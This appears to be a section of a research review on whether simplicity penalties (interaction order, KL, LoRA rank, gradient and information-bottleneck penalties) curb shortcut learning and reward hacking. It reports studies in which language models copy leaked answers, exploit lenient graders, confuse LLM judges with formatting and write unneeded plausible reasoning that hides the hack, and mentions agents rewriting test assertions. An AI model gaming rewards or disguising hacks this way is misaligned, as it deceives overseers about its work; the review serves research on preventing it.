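Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured interactions by context size in networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tables. Interactions were strong when the context held less than about 10% of the inputs or more than about 90%, and weak in between. Their explanation is that medium-sized contexts are so numerous that their training signals largely cancel out. With 12 inputs, a given pair has one empty context, one full context of ten inputs, and 252 contexts of five. Under the assumption that the signals average to zero, they proved that the strength of learning at order m is proportional to

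(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m)

where n is the number of inputs. For 12 inputs, order 5 gets about 3% of the learning strength of order 0, and order 10 gets about 9%. Ordinary networks thus do learn some high-order interactions, which gives a penalty something to remove.

Computing every interaction during training would take far too long. An earlier paper by the same group, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), introduced a method that uses random contexts instead. For each image, it draws a random set S₁ containing a share r₁ of the inputs, and a larger set S₂ that includes S₁ and contains a share r₂. It then calculates, for each class,

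difference = v(S₂) − (r₂ / r₁) × v(S₁)

The factor r₂ / r₁ removes the separate contributions of single inputs. If a network's score were just the sum of separate contributions from image patches, a random 70% of the patches would give 70% of the full score on average. Multiplying by 1 / 0.7 would recover the full score, so the average difference would be zero. Any remaining difference comes from interactions, mainly of orders around r₁ × n, and none much above r₂ × n.

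The method has two losses based on these differences. One encourages interactions in the chosen range, by treating the differences as class scores and training the network to predict the correct label from them. The other penalizes such interactions, by training the network to make the differences useless for prediction, so that they give every class the same probability. The total objective is

classification loss + λ₁ × encouraging loss + λ₂ × penalizing loss

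To get a low-order network, Deng and colleagues set λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 1, and penalized the range from 70% to 100% of the inputs. For a high-order network, they penalized the range from 0% to 50%. The penalty isn't perfectly selective, because the differences also contain some interactions from outside the target range. Still, measurements after training showed that the targeted orders had become much weaker.

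### What low-order networks do better and worse

In the 2021 experiments, favouring low-order or high-order interactions in training made little difference to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network scored 90.0% with low-order training, 90.5% with normal training and 90.8% with high-order training. The clearest difference was in robustness to small adversarial perturbations of the input. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had found that these perturbations mainly disrupt high-order interactions. In a standard ResNet-18, the average interaction at 95% of the inputs fell from 0.01 to −0.059 under attack, while low-order interactions changed only slightly.

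Deng and colleagues followed this up by attacking high-order networks trained on two tabular datasets. On census data, an eight-layer high-order network kept only 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.3% for an ordinary network. Their main comparison covered only ordinary and high-order networks, so it showed that high-order training reduces robustness to attack but did not test whether penalizing high-order interactions improves it.

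The 2025 paper added low-order networks to this comparison and measured how well each type fits its training data. The table gives its results for VGG-16 on two image datasets, and for eight-layer networks on census data and data about commercials in television news.

| Measure | Low-order | Ordinary | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gap between training and test loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.614 |
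| Training loss, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Gap between training and test loss, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |
| Accuracy under attack, census | 44.7% | 39.3% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, commercials | 28.9% | 25.9% | 20.6% |

Low-order networks fitted the training data less closely, but their losses rose less on new data. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding this rise to the training loss gives a test loss of about 1.98 for the low-order network and 2.99 for the ordinary one. Deng and colleagues report similar accuracies for the different types of network, so the low-order networks probably made about as many mistakes, but with less confidence.

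The gain in robustness is modest, at three to five percentage points across the four comparisons with ordinary networks. The wide gap between low-order and high-order networks on census data comes mostly from how badly the high-order ones did. Networks trained toward middle orders also did badly there. The eight-layer version scored 18.1% under attack, less than half the ordinary network's score, even though ordinary networks have plenty of high-order interactions. So lower order did not always mean greater robustness, and changing the balance of orders may have drawbacks of its own.

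Deng and colleagues also tested whether the networks used the overall structure of an image. They compared hiding random patches of each test image, which breaks up the object, with hiding only the edges of the image, which leaves the object's outline largely intact. High-order networks were much more accurate when only the edges were missing. Low-order networks were about as accurate with random patches missing as with the edges missing, and sometimes more accurate, so they made little use of the arrangement of an object's parts.

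The masking experiment may matter more for shortcuts than the other results, because it gives some evidence about which cue a network relies on. It suggests that a low-order network would have trouble with a core feature that depends on shape. The loss gap and the adversarial result don't provide evidence about cues. The loss gap compares training data with test data from the same source, where a shortcut still works. An adversarial perturbation changes many inputs slightly, whereas a shortcut fails when a whole cue, such as the background, points to the wrong answer.

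### Identical data and opposite answers

The theory that uses degree explains why a preference for low order can be right or wrong on exactly the same training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions whose inputs are all either 1 or −1. One can write any such function as a sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

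½ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

Its degree is 3, because its longest product has three variables.

Abbe and colleagues studied what a network learns if some combinations of inputs never occur in training. Many functions then fit the training data perfectly and differ only on the missing combinations. They ranked these functions by the sum of the squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, breaking ties by the sum for the next degree down. They proved that certain simple networks, including very wide ones in which only the last layer is trained, approach the lowest-ranked function. In experiments with 15 inputs, Transformers also learned functions very close to it.

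The simplest example has two inputs, with x₂ fixed at 1 throughout training. Suppose the designers want either x₁ or the product x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Label if the target is x₁ | Label if the target is x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |

The training rows are the same for both targets, so a network biased toward low-degree functions learns x₁ in either case. That function is correct on every example if the target is x₁, but wrong on every example with x₂ = −1 if the target is x₁x₂.

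Both cases have natural counterparts. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and a red pixel, the unwanted rule is x₁x₂, which swaps its answers when the pixel isn't red. The low-degree preference correctly rules it out, as does a limit on the number of features. But suppose that x₁ records whether a review contains "good" or "bad," and x₂ is −1 if "not" comes before that word. If "not" never occurs in the training reviews, the same preference produces a classifier that classifies "not good" as praise.

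An explicit penalty would settle the matter in the same direction. The functions that combine x₁ and x₁x₂ and fit the training data all have the form

(1 − α) × x₁ + α × x₁x₂

The functions (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ all have zero training loss, so any penalty on the coefficient of x₁x₂, however small, selects α = 0. On the missing examples, where x₂ = −1, the function equals (1 − 2α)x₁, so it has the same sign as the product x₁x₂ only if α is above one half.

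Abbe and colleagues measured α for this target in Transformers with 16 inputs. As in most language models, each position could read only itself and earlier positions. When the network had explicit information about positions, α was between 0 and 0.17 for all eight placements of the two relevant inputs. Without that information, α was at most 0.15 for six placements but 0.47 and 0.55 for the other two. Even the network with α = 0.55 had learned almost nothing useful about the missing examples, since its output on them was only −0.1 × x₁. The preference for low degree was also weaker in some other architectures and at very large learning rates.

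Abbe and colleagues regard a preference for low degree as a form of Occam's razor that may be wrong for reasoning tasks, and suggest that favoring symmetry or short description length may often work better. In one test, the inputs were arranged in a circle, and the target was the sum of 15 products, each of three neighboring inputs. The training data left out one combination of values for the first three inputs. A Transformer did not learn the product of those three inputs and had an error of 8.14 on the missing examples. Penalizing the model when reordering the inputs changed its output reduced the error to 0.95, but the designers had to know in advance that the target had some symmetry of this kind.

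### When the shortcut has the lower degree

In the two-input example, no data contradict the simple rule. But real shortcuts usually have a few counterexamples, which might be enough to teach a network the more complex rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied this case for networks with one hidden layer in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their setup, the core feature is whether two inputs differ, which is a product of degree 2, and the shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label.

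LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The loss on most examples is then small, so learning slows down and the core feature stays suppressed. If counterexamples are rare enough (their share has to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows), accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. When the share of counterexamples stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, although it retains the shortcut.

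Their networks had no explicit penalty. A small calculation suggests what one would do. Suppose a model outputs a × core + b × shortcut, where the core feature is a product of two inputs that always equals the label, and the shortcut is a single input that matches it 95% of the time. The objective is the average squared error plus λ × a², a penalty only on the degree-2 term. With unlimited data, the best coefficients are

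a = 0.19 / (0.19 + λ)

b = 0.9 × (1 − a)

The output is then the correct label multiplied by a + b when the shortcut is right, and by a − b when it is wrong.

| λ | Core coefficient a | Shortcut coefficient b | Output where the shortcut is right | Output where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
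| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.94 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.60 |

A negative number in the last column means the model gets every counterexample wrong, which happens when λ is above about 0.21. On the other 95% of the data, the output hardly changes. If only 1% of examples are counterexamples, the threshold falls to about 0.04, and if there are none, any positive λ removes the core feature completely.

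This kind of penalty helps when the intended function is the simpler one. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *Trapped by simplicity*. They trained Transformers on strings of bits, some of which they had flipped at random, and tested them on clean strings. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the expected number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. For functions with outputs of 1 and −1, sensitivity equals the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients, so it is closely related to the measure that Abbe and colleagues used.

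In the constructed case, the Transformers settled on a wrong function that was about as accurate on noisy data as the right one, and adding a penalty on sensitivity let them escape it. For most of the random functions, however, the best function for noisy inputs tended to be less sensitive than the true one, because noise obscures high-degree products most. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, a single bit keeps 80% of its correlation with its true value, but a product of four bits keeps only 41%. The Transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed on clean data, and a penalty on sensitivity would presumably make their clean-data accuracy worse.

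### Are shortcuts low-order?

Many known shortcuts, such as a digit's color, a watermark or a keyword, depend on only a few inputs. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu et al., 2021) found that interactions with small contexts mostly reflect local colors, edges and textures. Recognizing an object by its overall shape requires combining many parts of the image. If the shortcut is a patch of color and the core feature is a shape, a penalty on high-order interactions favors the shortcut.

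Backgrounds are a partial exception. Cheng and colleagues describe a network that classified photographs of the red-breasted merganser, a waterbird, using high-order interactions between the bird and the ocean behind it. Hiding either one hurt the classification. A penalty might weaken those interactions, but it could leave the network relying on the texture of water alone, which takes much less context to recognize.

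The best argument for the penalty is that it may discourage networks from memorizing the counterexamples to a shortcut. Cheng and colleagues gave random labels to some training images and found that the network relied more on high-order interactions for these images than for normal ones. The argument assumes that networks memorize counterexamples in the same way. Even if they do, a penalized network may still misclassify the counterexamples instead of learning the core feature, as with an L2 penalty. The low-order networks' higher training losses are a reason to worry about this, though lower confidence across all examples would also raise the loss.

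None of these studies tested the interaction losses on Waterbirds or any other shortcut benchmark, and there appears to be no published test of them on reward hacking. Testing them on Waterbirds would be fairly easy, since the method needs only masked copies of the training images, and worst-group accuracy would show whether the penalty made the network rely more on the bird or the background. A coding agent would be harder to study because its behavior spans many steps. It may need only a few words of context to recognize a test file and rewrite an assertion, while repairing a bug can depend on many distant parts of a program. In that case, the penalty would favor the hack over the repair.

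## Do simplicity penalties reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own answers, so a hack affects training only after the model has found it. A penalty could help by making the hack harder to find or less rewarding. Researchers have tested penalties on how far the model moves from its starting point, how sensitive its reward is to small changes in its weights, and how much information the reward model can use.

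### The charge for leaving the starting model

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the proxy reward scores them. Each update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from the model it started as:

objective = average proxy reward − β × KL

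KL = average, over the trained model's answers, of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, divided by ln 2, is the number of extra bits needed to send the trained model's answers in a code designed for the starting model. The KL penalty therefore resembles a description-length penalty in which the starting model defines the code, but it applies to behavior rather than weights. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that the penalty keeps the reward model's scores relevant by stopping the policy from drifting too far from the starting model.

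The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, hacks it in 0.1%, and otherwise fails. If honest solutions and hacks both earn a reward of 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so honest solutions remain 200 times as common as hacks. If the model solves a harder problem honestly in only 0.01% of attempts but still hacks it in 0.1%, hacks end up 10 times as common as honest solutions. The value of β does not affect either ratio.

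The value of β matters when the hack scores higher than the honest solution. Suppose the honest solution to the first problem scores only 0.5. The ratio then shifts toward the hack by a factor of e^(0.5 / β). With β at 0.1, this factor is 148, and honest solutions remain slightly more common than hacks. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, and hacks become 110 times as common as honest solutions.

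The KL penalty favors whatever the starting model already tends to do, which helps only if that is the intended behavior. It also doesn't separate large honest improvements from large dishonest ones. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* compared a model trained on math problems with leaked answers to one trained without the leaks. KL rose in much the same way in both runs, so capping it would have held back the honest model about as much as the hacking one.

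### How small an update can be

Another way to keep changes small is to limit the update to the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each weight matrix:

new weights = old weights + B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The width of B is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

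In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a very low rank was enough for reinforcement learning. Models trained with rank-1 LoRA learned to solve math problems as well as models with all their weights trained. The company had expected this because reinforcement learning supplies little information. The reward for a whole answer supplies about one bit, whereas every word of a worked example in supervised training supplies some information. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards supplied about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 correction had about 3 million trainable parameters to store them.

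Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method fixes a set of random changes to the model's weights in advance and trains only how much of each to add. Many layers can share the same amounts. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on six sets of math problems.

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy |
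|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training the 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Supervised training was much less effective with so few numbers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, training 13 numbers gave 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training.

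Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

These experiments measured learning rather than reward hacking, but they suggest that capping the size of the update is a poor way to prevent hacking. If a 208-bit update can make a model substantially better at math, a similarly small update could probably teach it to copy a leaked answer. A cap tight enough to prevent that would probably also prevent much of the legitimate improvement.

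Evidence on how higher ranks affect learning is mixed. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a Qwen model learned about equally well at low ranks and somewhat worse at rank 64, but collapsed at rank 128 and above. All runs used the same settings and one random seed. Thinking Machines saw almost identical learning at every rank after choosing the best learning rate for each, so the collapse may reflect settings unsuited to large updates. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) gave small models 24 hours of training each. Two earned more reward at rank 256 than at lower ranks, while a model already specialized in math became unstable. None of these results shows whether a lower rank makes a model less likely to hack.

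### Hacks that take less reasoning

A hack's simplicity can be measured by the size of the update or by how much reasoning the model needs each time it uses the hack. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* measures the reasoning needed by cutting off a model's written reasoning at various points and making it answer immediately. The score is the area under a graph of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area is about 0.2 if the model can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if 10% is enough.

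The researchers trained models on math and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the correct answer to a math problem appeared as its ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. Models that had learned to use a loophole could earn the reward early in their reasoning, while models that solved the problem needed nearly all of theirs. Reasoning length could not be used to tell them apart, because the hacking models wrote plausible working that they didn't need. With the leaked ID numbers, the score identified hacked answers almost perfectly. On the same measure, where 1 is perfect, a much larger model that read the reasoning reached only about 0.7.

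The researchers also made the leak harder to use by replacing the answer with an arithmetic expression, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Each extra step delayed the hack, but even with three steps the model eventually earned nearly the full reward. Making a hack more complex can therefore delay it without preventing it, at least while the hack remains easier than the task.

For such loopholes, a penalty on reasoning effort would favor the hack. The researchers did not test the opposite, a penalty for earning the reward with too little reasoning, but they expect a model would learn to hack in a way that shows only once the reasoning is complete.

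Some hacks take more work, such as storing a compiler's outputs in a long table. But a model is likely to find the easy ones first, since it has to produce a hack by chance before training can reinforce it.

### Flat solutions and short descriptions

Flatness is a less direct measure of simplicity. A model is flatter, or less sharp, when small shifts in its weights change the training objective less.

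Flat solutions have shorter descriptions because their weights need less precision. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it must be accurate to within 0.01, it can take 100 possible values, and specifying one takes 6.6 bits. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, there are only 10 possible values, and specifying one takes 3.3 bits. Over a million such weights, the flatter solution saves 3.3 million bits. The smooth description-length penalty of Shaw and colleagues used the same idea.

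The connection is loose because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness, like its weight norm, without changing its behavior. Flatness is also less clearly connected to hacking than to ordinary generalization. Researchers have long associated flat solutions with similar performance on training and test data. In reinforcement learning, that would mean a similar proxy reward on new prompts, but the model could still be earning that reward by hacking.

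Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that flatness also keeps the proxy reward accurate. They wanted an alternative to the KL penalty, which slows training and which the developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, have dropped for tasks with rule-based rewards. Their objective is

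average proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that shows how the average reward responds to a small change in that weight. It is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, but training always hovers near the top, where a sharp peak has steeper slopes than a broad one. If the reward falls by ½ × c × w² at a distance w from the peak, the slope is c × w. At a distance of 0.1, the squared slope is 0.01 for a broad peak with c = 1 and 100 for a narrow one with c = 100. Penalizing the squared slope therefore pushes training toward broad peaks.

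To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients is used to reduce the penalty. In one set of experiments, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

### Why a sharp peak suggests a wrong reward

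The argument of Ackermann and colleagues has three steps.

1. Penalizing the gradient leads training to a flat region of the weights.
2. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in the answers. If the reward hardly responds to the former, it hardly responds to the latter either. The model will then rarely produce two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar answers deserve similar true rewards, such a pair is a sign that the proxy is wrong. Fewer pairs of this kind therefore remove one source of error in the proxy.

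They make the third step precise with the standard model of human preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is

σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose that some pairs of similar answers differ by more than K in proxy reward but by at most D in true reward, with K larger than D. The proxy's loss on preference data then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

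2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × (share of such pairs)

If K is 2 and D is 0.5, the proxy predicts that people will prefer one answer over the other at least 88% of the time, but the correct figure is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

The second step assumes that answers vary continuously, with random noise around an average answer. Language models choose from a fixed list of words, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. The third step is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest measuring similarity by meaning instead of wording.

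The argument is also limited, because it shows only that sharp differences in reward between similar answers imply an inaccurate proxy. A proxy can be flat in a region and still be inaccurate if it consistently rewards a wrong behavior across a broad range of answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could then cause reward hacking, although they did not observe this.

### Results of penalizing the gradient

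Their clearest test used math problems from GSM8K. In one version, a rule checked whether the final answer was correct. In the other, a small language model acted as judge and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The judge had the correct answer, but the model in training could confuse it with extra brackets and formatting tags. The table gives true accuracy on new problems for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

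| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model learned to satisfy the judge and lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty and the gradient penalty both prevented this collapse, and the gradient penalty gave better accuracy. The gradient grew as the hacking began, which fits the theory that this hack lay on a sharp peak.

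With the rule, part of the reward was for correct formatting, and the model trained with the gradient penalty earned slightly less of this part but solved more problems. On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unpenalized model improved on the hardest questions at first and then got worse, while the penalized one kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues count the unpenalized model's focus on easy questions as reward hacking. This stretches the term, because the model still answers those questions correctly.

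They also trained models to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano later judged the results against reference answers. For a model with 3 billion weights, the win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. For the two smaller models, the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points.

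More evidence for the theory comes from a variant of the KL penalty that regularly replaces its reference, the starting model, with the current model. Each replacement lets the model move further, and the formula for the best policy implies that several rounds should have the same optimum as one round with a weaker penalty. In a test on summarizing forum posts, however, no weaker KL penalty did as well as the variant. During each round, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's loss eventually fell together. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for one small model but did not rise for the strongest of the four models tested. A weaker KL penalty can't explain the improvement, though the falling measures don't prove that flatness caused it.

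### A loophole that flatness did not close

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the gradient penalty on a different kind of hack. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the math problems with leaked answers used in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, and measured its true reward on problems without the leak. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at a nearby point where the objective is worse. Ackermann and colleagues describe this method as a special case of penalizing the gradient.

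Their own method limits the directions of the updates:

1. Train the model briefly on clean worked solutions, and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of that change in the matrix's output.
3. In reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those trusted directions, with more weight on the stronger ones.

The table shows the true reward at its highest point and after one and two passes through the training problems.

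| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both flatness methods delayed the hack, but after two passes neither model could solve any problems without the leaked answer. All the runs also had a KL penalty, but with β at 0.001 it was far too weak to matter. If the starting model would copy the leaked answer once in a million attempts, the KL divergence for always copying it is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 0.014, compared with a reward of 1.

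The results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the hacks differ. Confusing a judge with odd formatting may depend on details that small changes to the weights would spoil. Copying an ID number works on every problem, so such changes might do it little harm. This could be the flat but wrong solution that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, but Deng, Huang and colleagues did not report the flatness of their hacked models. Tuning may also have contributed, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty in their main comparison of reward models, while the later paper reports no such search for the competing methods.

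The trusted directions contain information that a generic penalty lacks. Suppose that learning to solve problems moves the weights one unit east, and learning to copy answers moves them one unit north. A penalty on the size of the movement treats both the same, and a flatness penalty distinguishes them only if one ends in a flatter place. A rule that allows only eastward movement blocks the hack, but it requires knowing which direction is east. Here that knowledge came from the clean solutions. If they had also contained leaked answers, the trusted directions might have included copying.

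The method also restricts the model severely, which could explain some of the benefit. The restriction seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the rank-1 experiments at Thinking Machines show that a model can still learn well from a narrow update when the update's direction is learned. A run confined to a random direction would help show how much the restriction contributes, but the comparison did not include one.

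The results also don't show that the hack is gone permanently. With one trusted direction, the model had not fully exploited the leak after 400 steps. With five or ten, Deng, Huang and colleagues report that it did not exploit the leak until step 200. The batch sizes suggest that two passes probably take about 190 steps, so the last column may stop just before the hacking begins. The researchers describe their work as preliminary.

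The peak scores in the table are also close, at 0.505 for plain reinforcement learning before it collapsed and 0.541 for the best method. A developer with clean test problems could have stopped the plain run early and kept most of the benefit. Anyone who can supply clean solutions for the trusted directions can probably supply clean test problems too.

### A bottleneck in the reward model

The penalties described so far apply to the model being trained. Another approach is to simplify the reward model, in the hope that it will have fewer flaws to exploit. InfoRM, introduced in 2024, does this with an information bottleneck. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the method.

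InfoRM first compresses an answer into a short list of numbers, called a code, and computes the score from the code alone. The objective is

information in the code about which answer people prefer − β × other information in the code about the answers

To limit the information, InfoRM adds random noise to the code. For each number in the code, the network chooses an average μ and a noise level s, and pays a charge of

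½ × (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

An average of 0 with a noise level of 1 has no penalty, but it is the same for every answer and so carries no information. An average of 2 with a noise level of 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits. The network should learn such precision only if it helps to predict people's preferences.

A simplicity penalty on the reward model removes details unrelated to the preferences in the training data. It may not remove shortcuts, because shortcuts predict those preferences. If people chose the longer of two answers 65% of the time, for example, length helps the reward model predict their choices and takes only a few bits to encode. A judgment about whether an argument is sound probably takes more, so a heavier penalty could remove information about soundness and keep information about length. The same can happen with the shortest description of a dataset.

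The bottleneck helped somewhat. On preference data similar to its training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. On four other benchmarks, it was more accurate for all four language models that Miao and colleagues tested, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers. The table shows how often InfoRM won and lost against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty; the remaining comparisons were ties. The "latent penalty" is a 2025 addition.

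| Language model | Helpfulness: InfoRM | Helpfulness: with latent penalty | Harmlessness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: with latent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% to 9.9% | 66.3% to 9.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% to 12.1% | 71.2% to 6.9% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% to 9.1% | 76.1% to 8.8% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% to 14.7% | 64.8% to 11.3% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |

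The bottleneck alone won easily on requests for help, but with two of the four models it lost more often than it won on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm. Miao and colleagues found that performance on the harm-avoidance prompts still declined late in training, which they interpret as remaining reward hacking.

The latent penalty came from the observation that, in the space of InfoRM's codes, hacked answers lay far from the answers the model had given before reinforcement learning, while normal answers stayed close. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, missed the point, or were wordy and repetitive. The pattern held for all four language models on 15 datasets. In an ordinary reward model, distance was not a reliable sign of hacking.

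The latent penalty subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward. The distance accounts for how much the original answers vary in each direction. If one number in the code has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across those answers, a value of 16 counts as three units away. Like the KL penalty, the latent penalty discourages the model from departing from its starting point, but a change of wording adds no penalty if the code stays the same. With this penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost in every row of the table. It also beat the combination of InfoRM and a KL penalty, by 57.0% to 13.0% for Llama2-7B on helpfulness and by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness.

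The bottleneck limits complexity, but the latent penalty relies on a set of reference answers, so its additional gains are not evidence that simplicity itself helps. Ye and colleagues target specific shortcuts rather than complexity in general. They penalize a reward model when its scores correlate with shortcuts that the designers have named, such as length, tone or agreement with the user.

### The penalties nobody has tried here

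None of these studies trained a language model with a sparsity penalty, or with a penalty on interaction order or explicit description length, and then measured reward hacking. Any claim that such penalties would reduce or worsen reward hacking is extrapolated from image classifiers and small artificial tasks.

Penalizing the number of weights that training changes may do little to reduce reward hacking. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning already changes relatively few weights, so the penalty would prevent few changes unless it was strict enough to interfere with learning.

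The leaked-answer problems would make a good test because the true reward is easy to measure and the complexity of the hack is adjustable. Researchers could train the same model with and without each penalty, first with the answer in plain view and then with an answer that takes several steps of arithmetic to decode, and they could also vary the difficulty of the problems. If simplicity is what matters, a penalty should make the model learn the hack faster when the problems are hard and the leak is easy to read, and more slowly when the problems are easy and decoding the leak takes longer than solving them.

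## Does a simpler model have a better goal?

Copying a leaked answer is a trick that works on one kind of problem. A more capable model might discover such tricks by comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best serves some goal. A complexity penalty could then influence which goal the model has, and so how it behaves in situations that never came up in training.

### Why the wrong goal may be shorter

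*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) analyzes models that search internally for outputs or plans that score high on some objective. Training selects such a model for its results, not for its objective. In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach a door and an agent trying to reach something red earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the second agent will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

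A penalty on description length could make internal search more likely, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. It could also favor goals that are short to describe. Many goals fit the training reward, and Hubinger and colleagues expect several of the wrong ones to be simpler than the intended one in most cases. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them goals such as food and avoiding pain. Those goals are short to describe because they relate directly to the senses, while a goal about genes would have required an inborn model of DNA.

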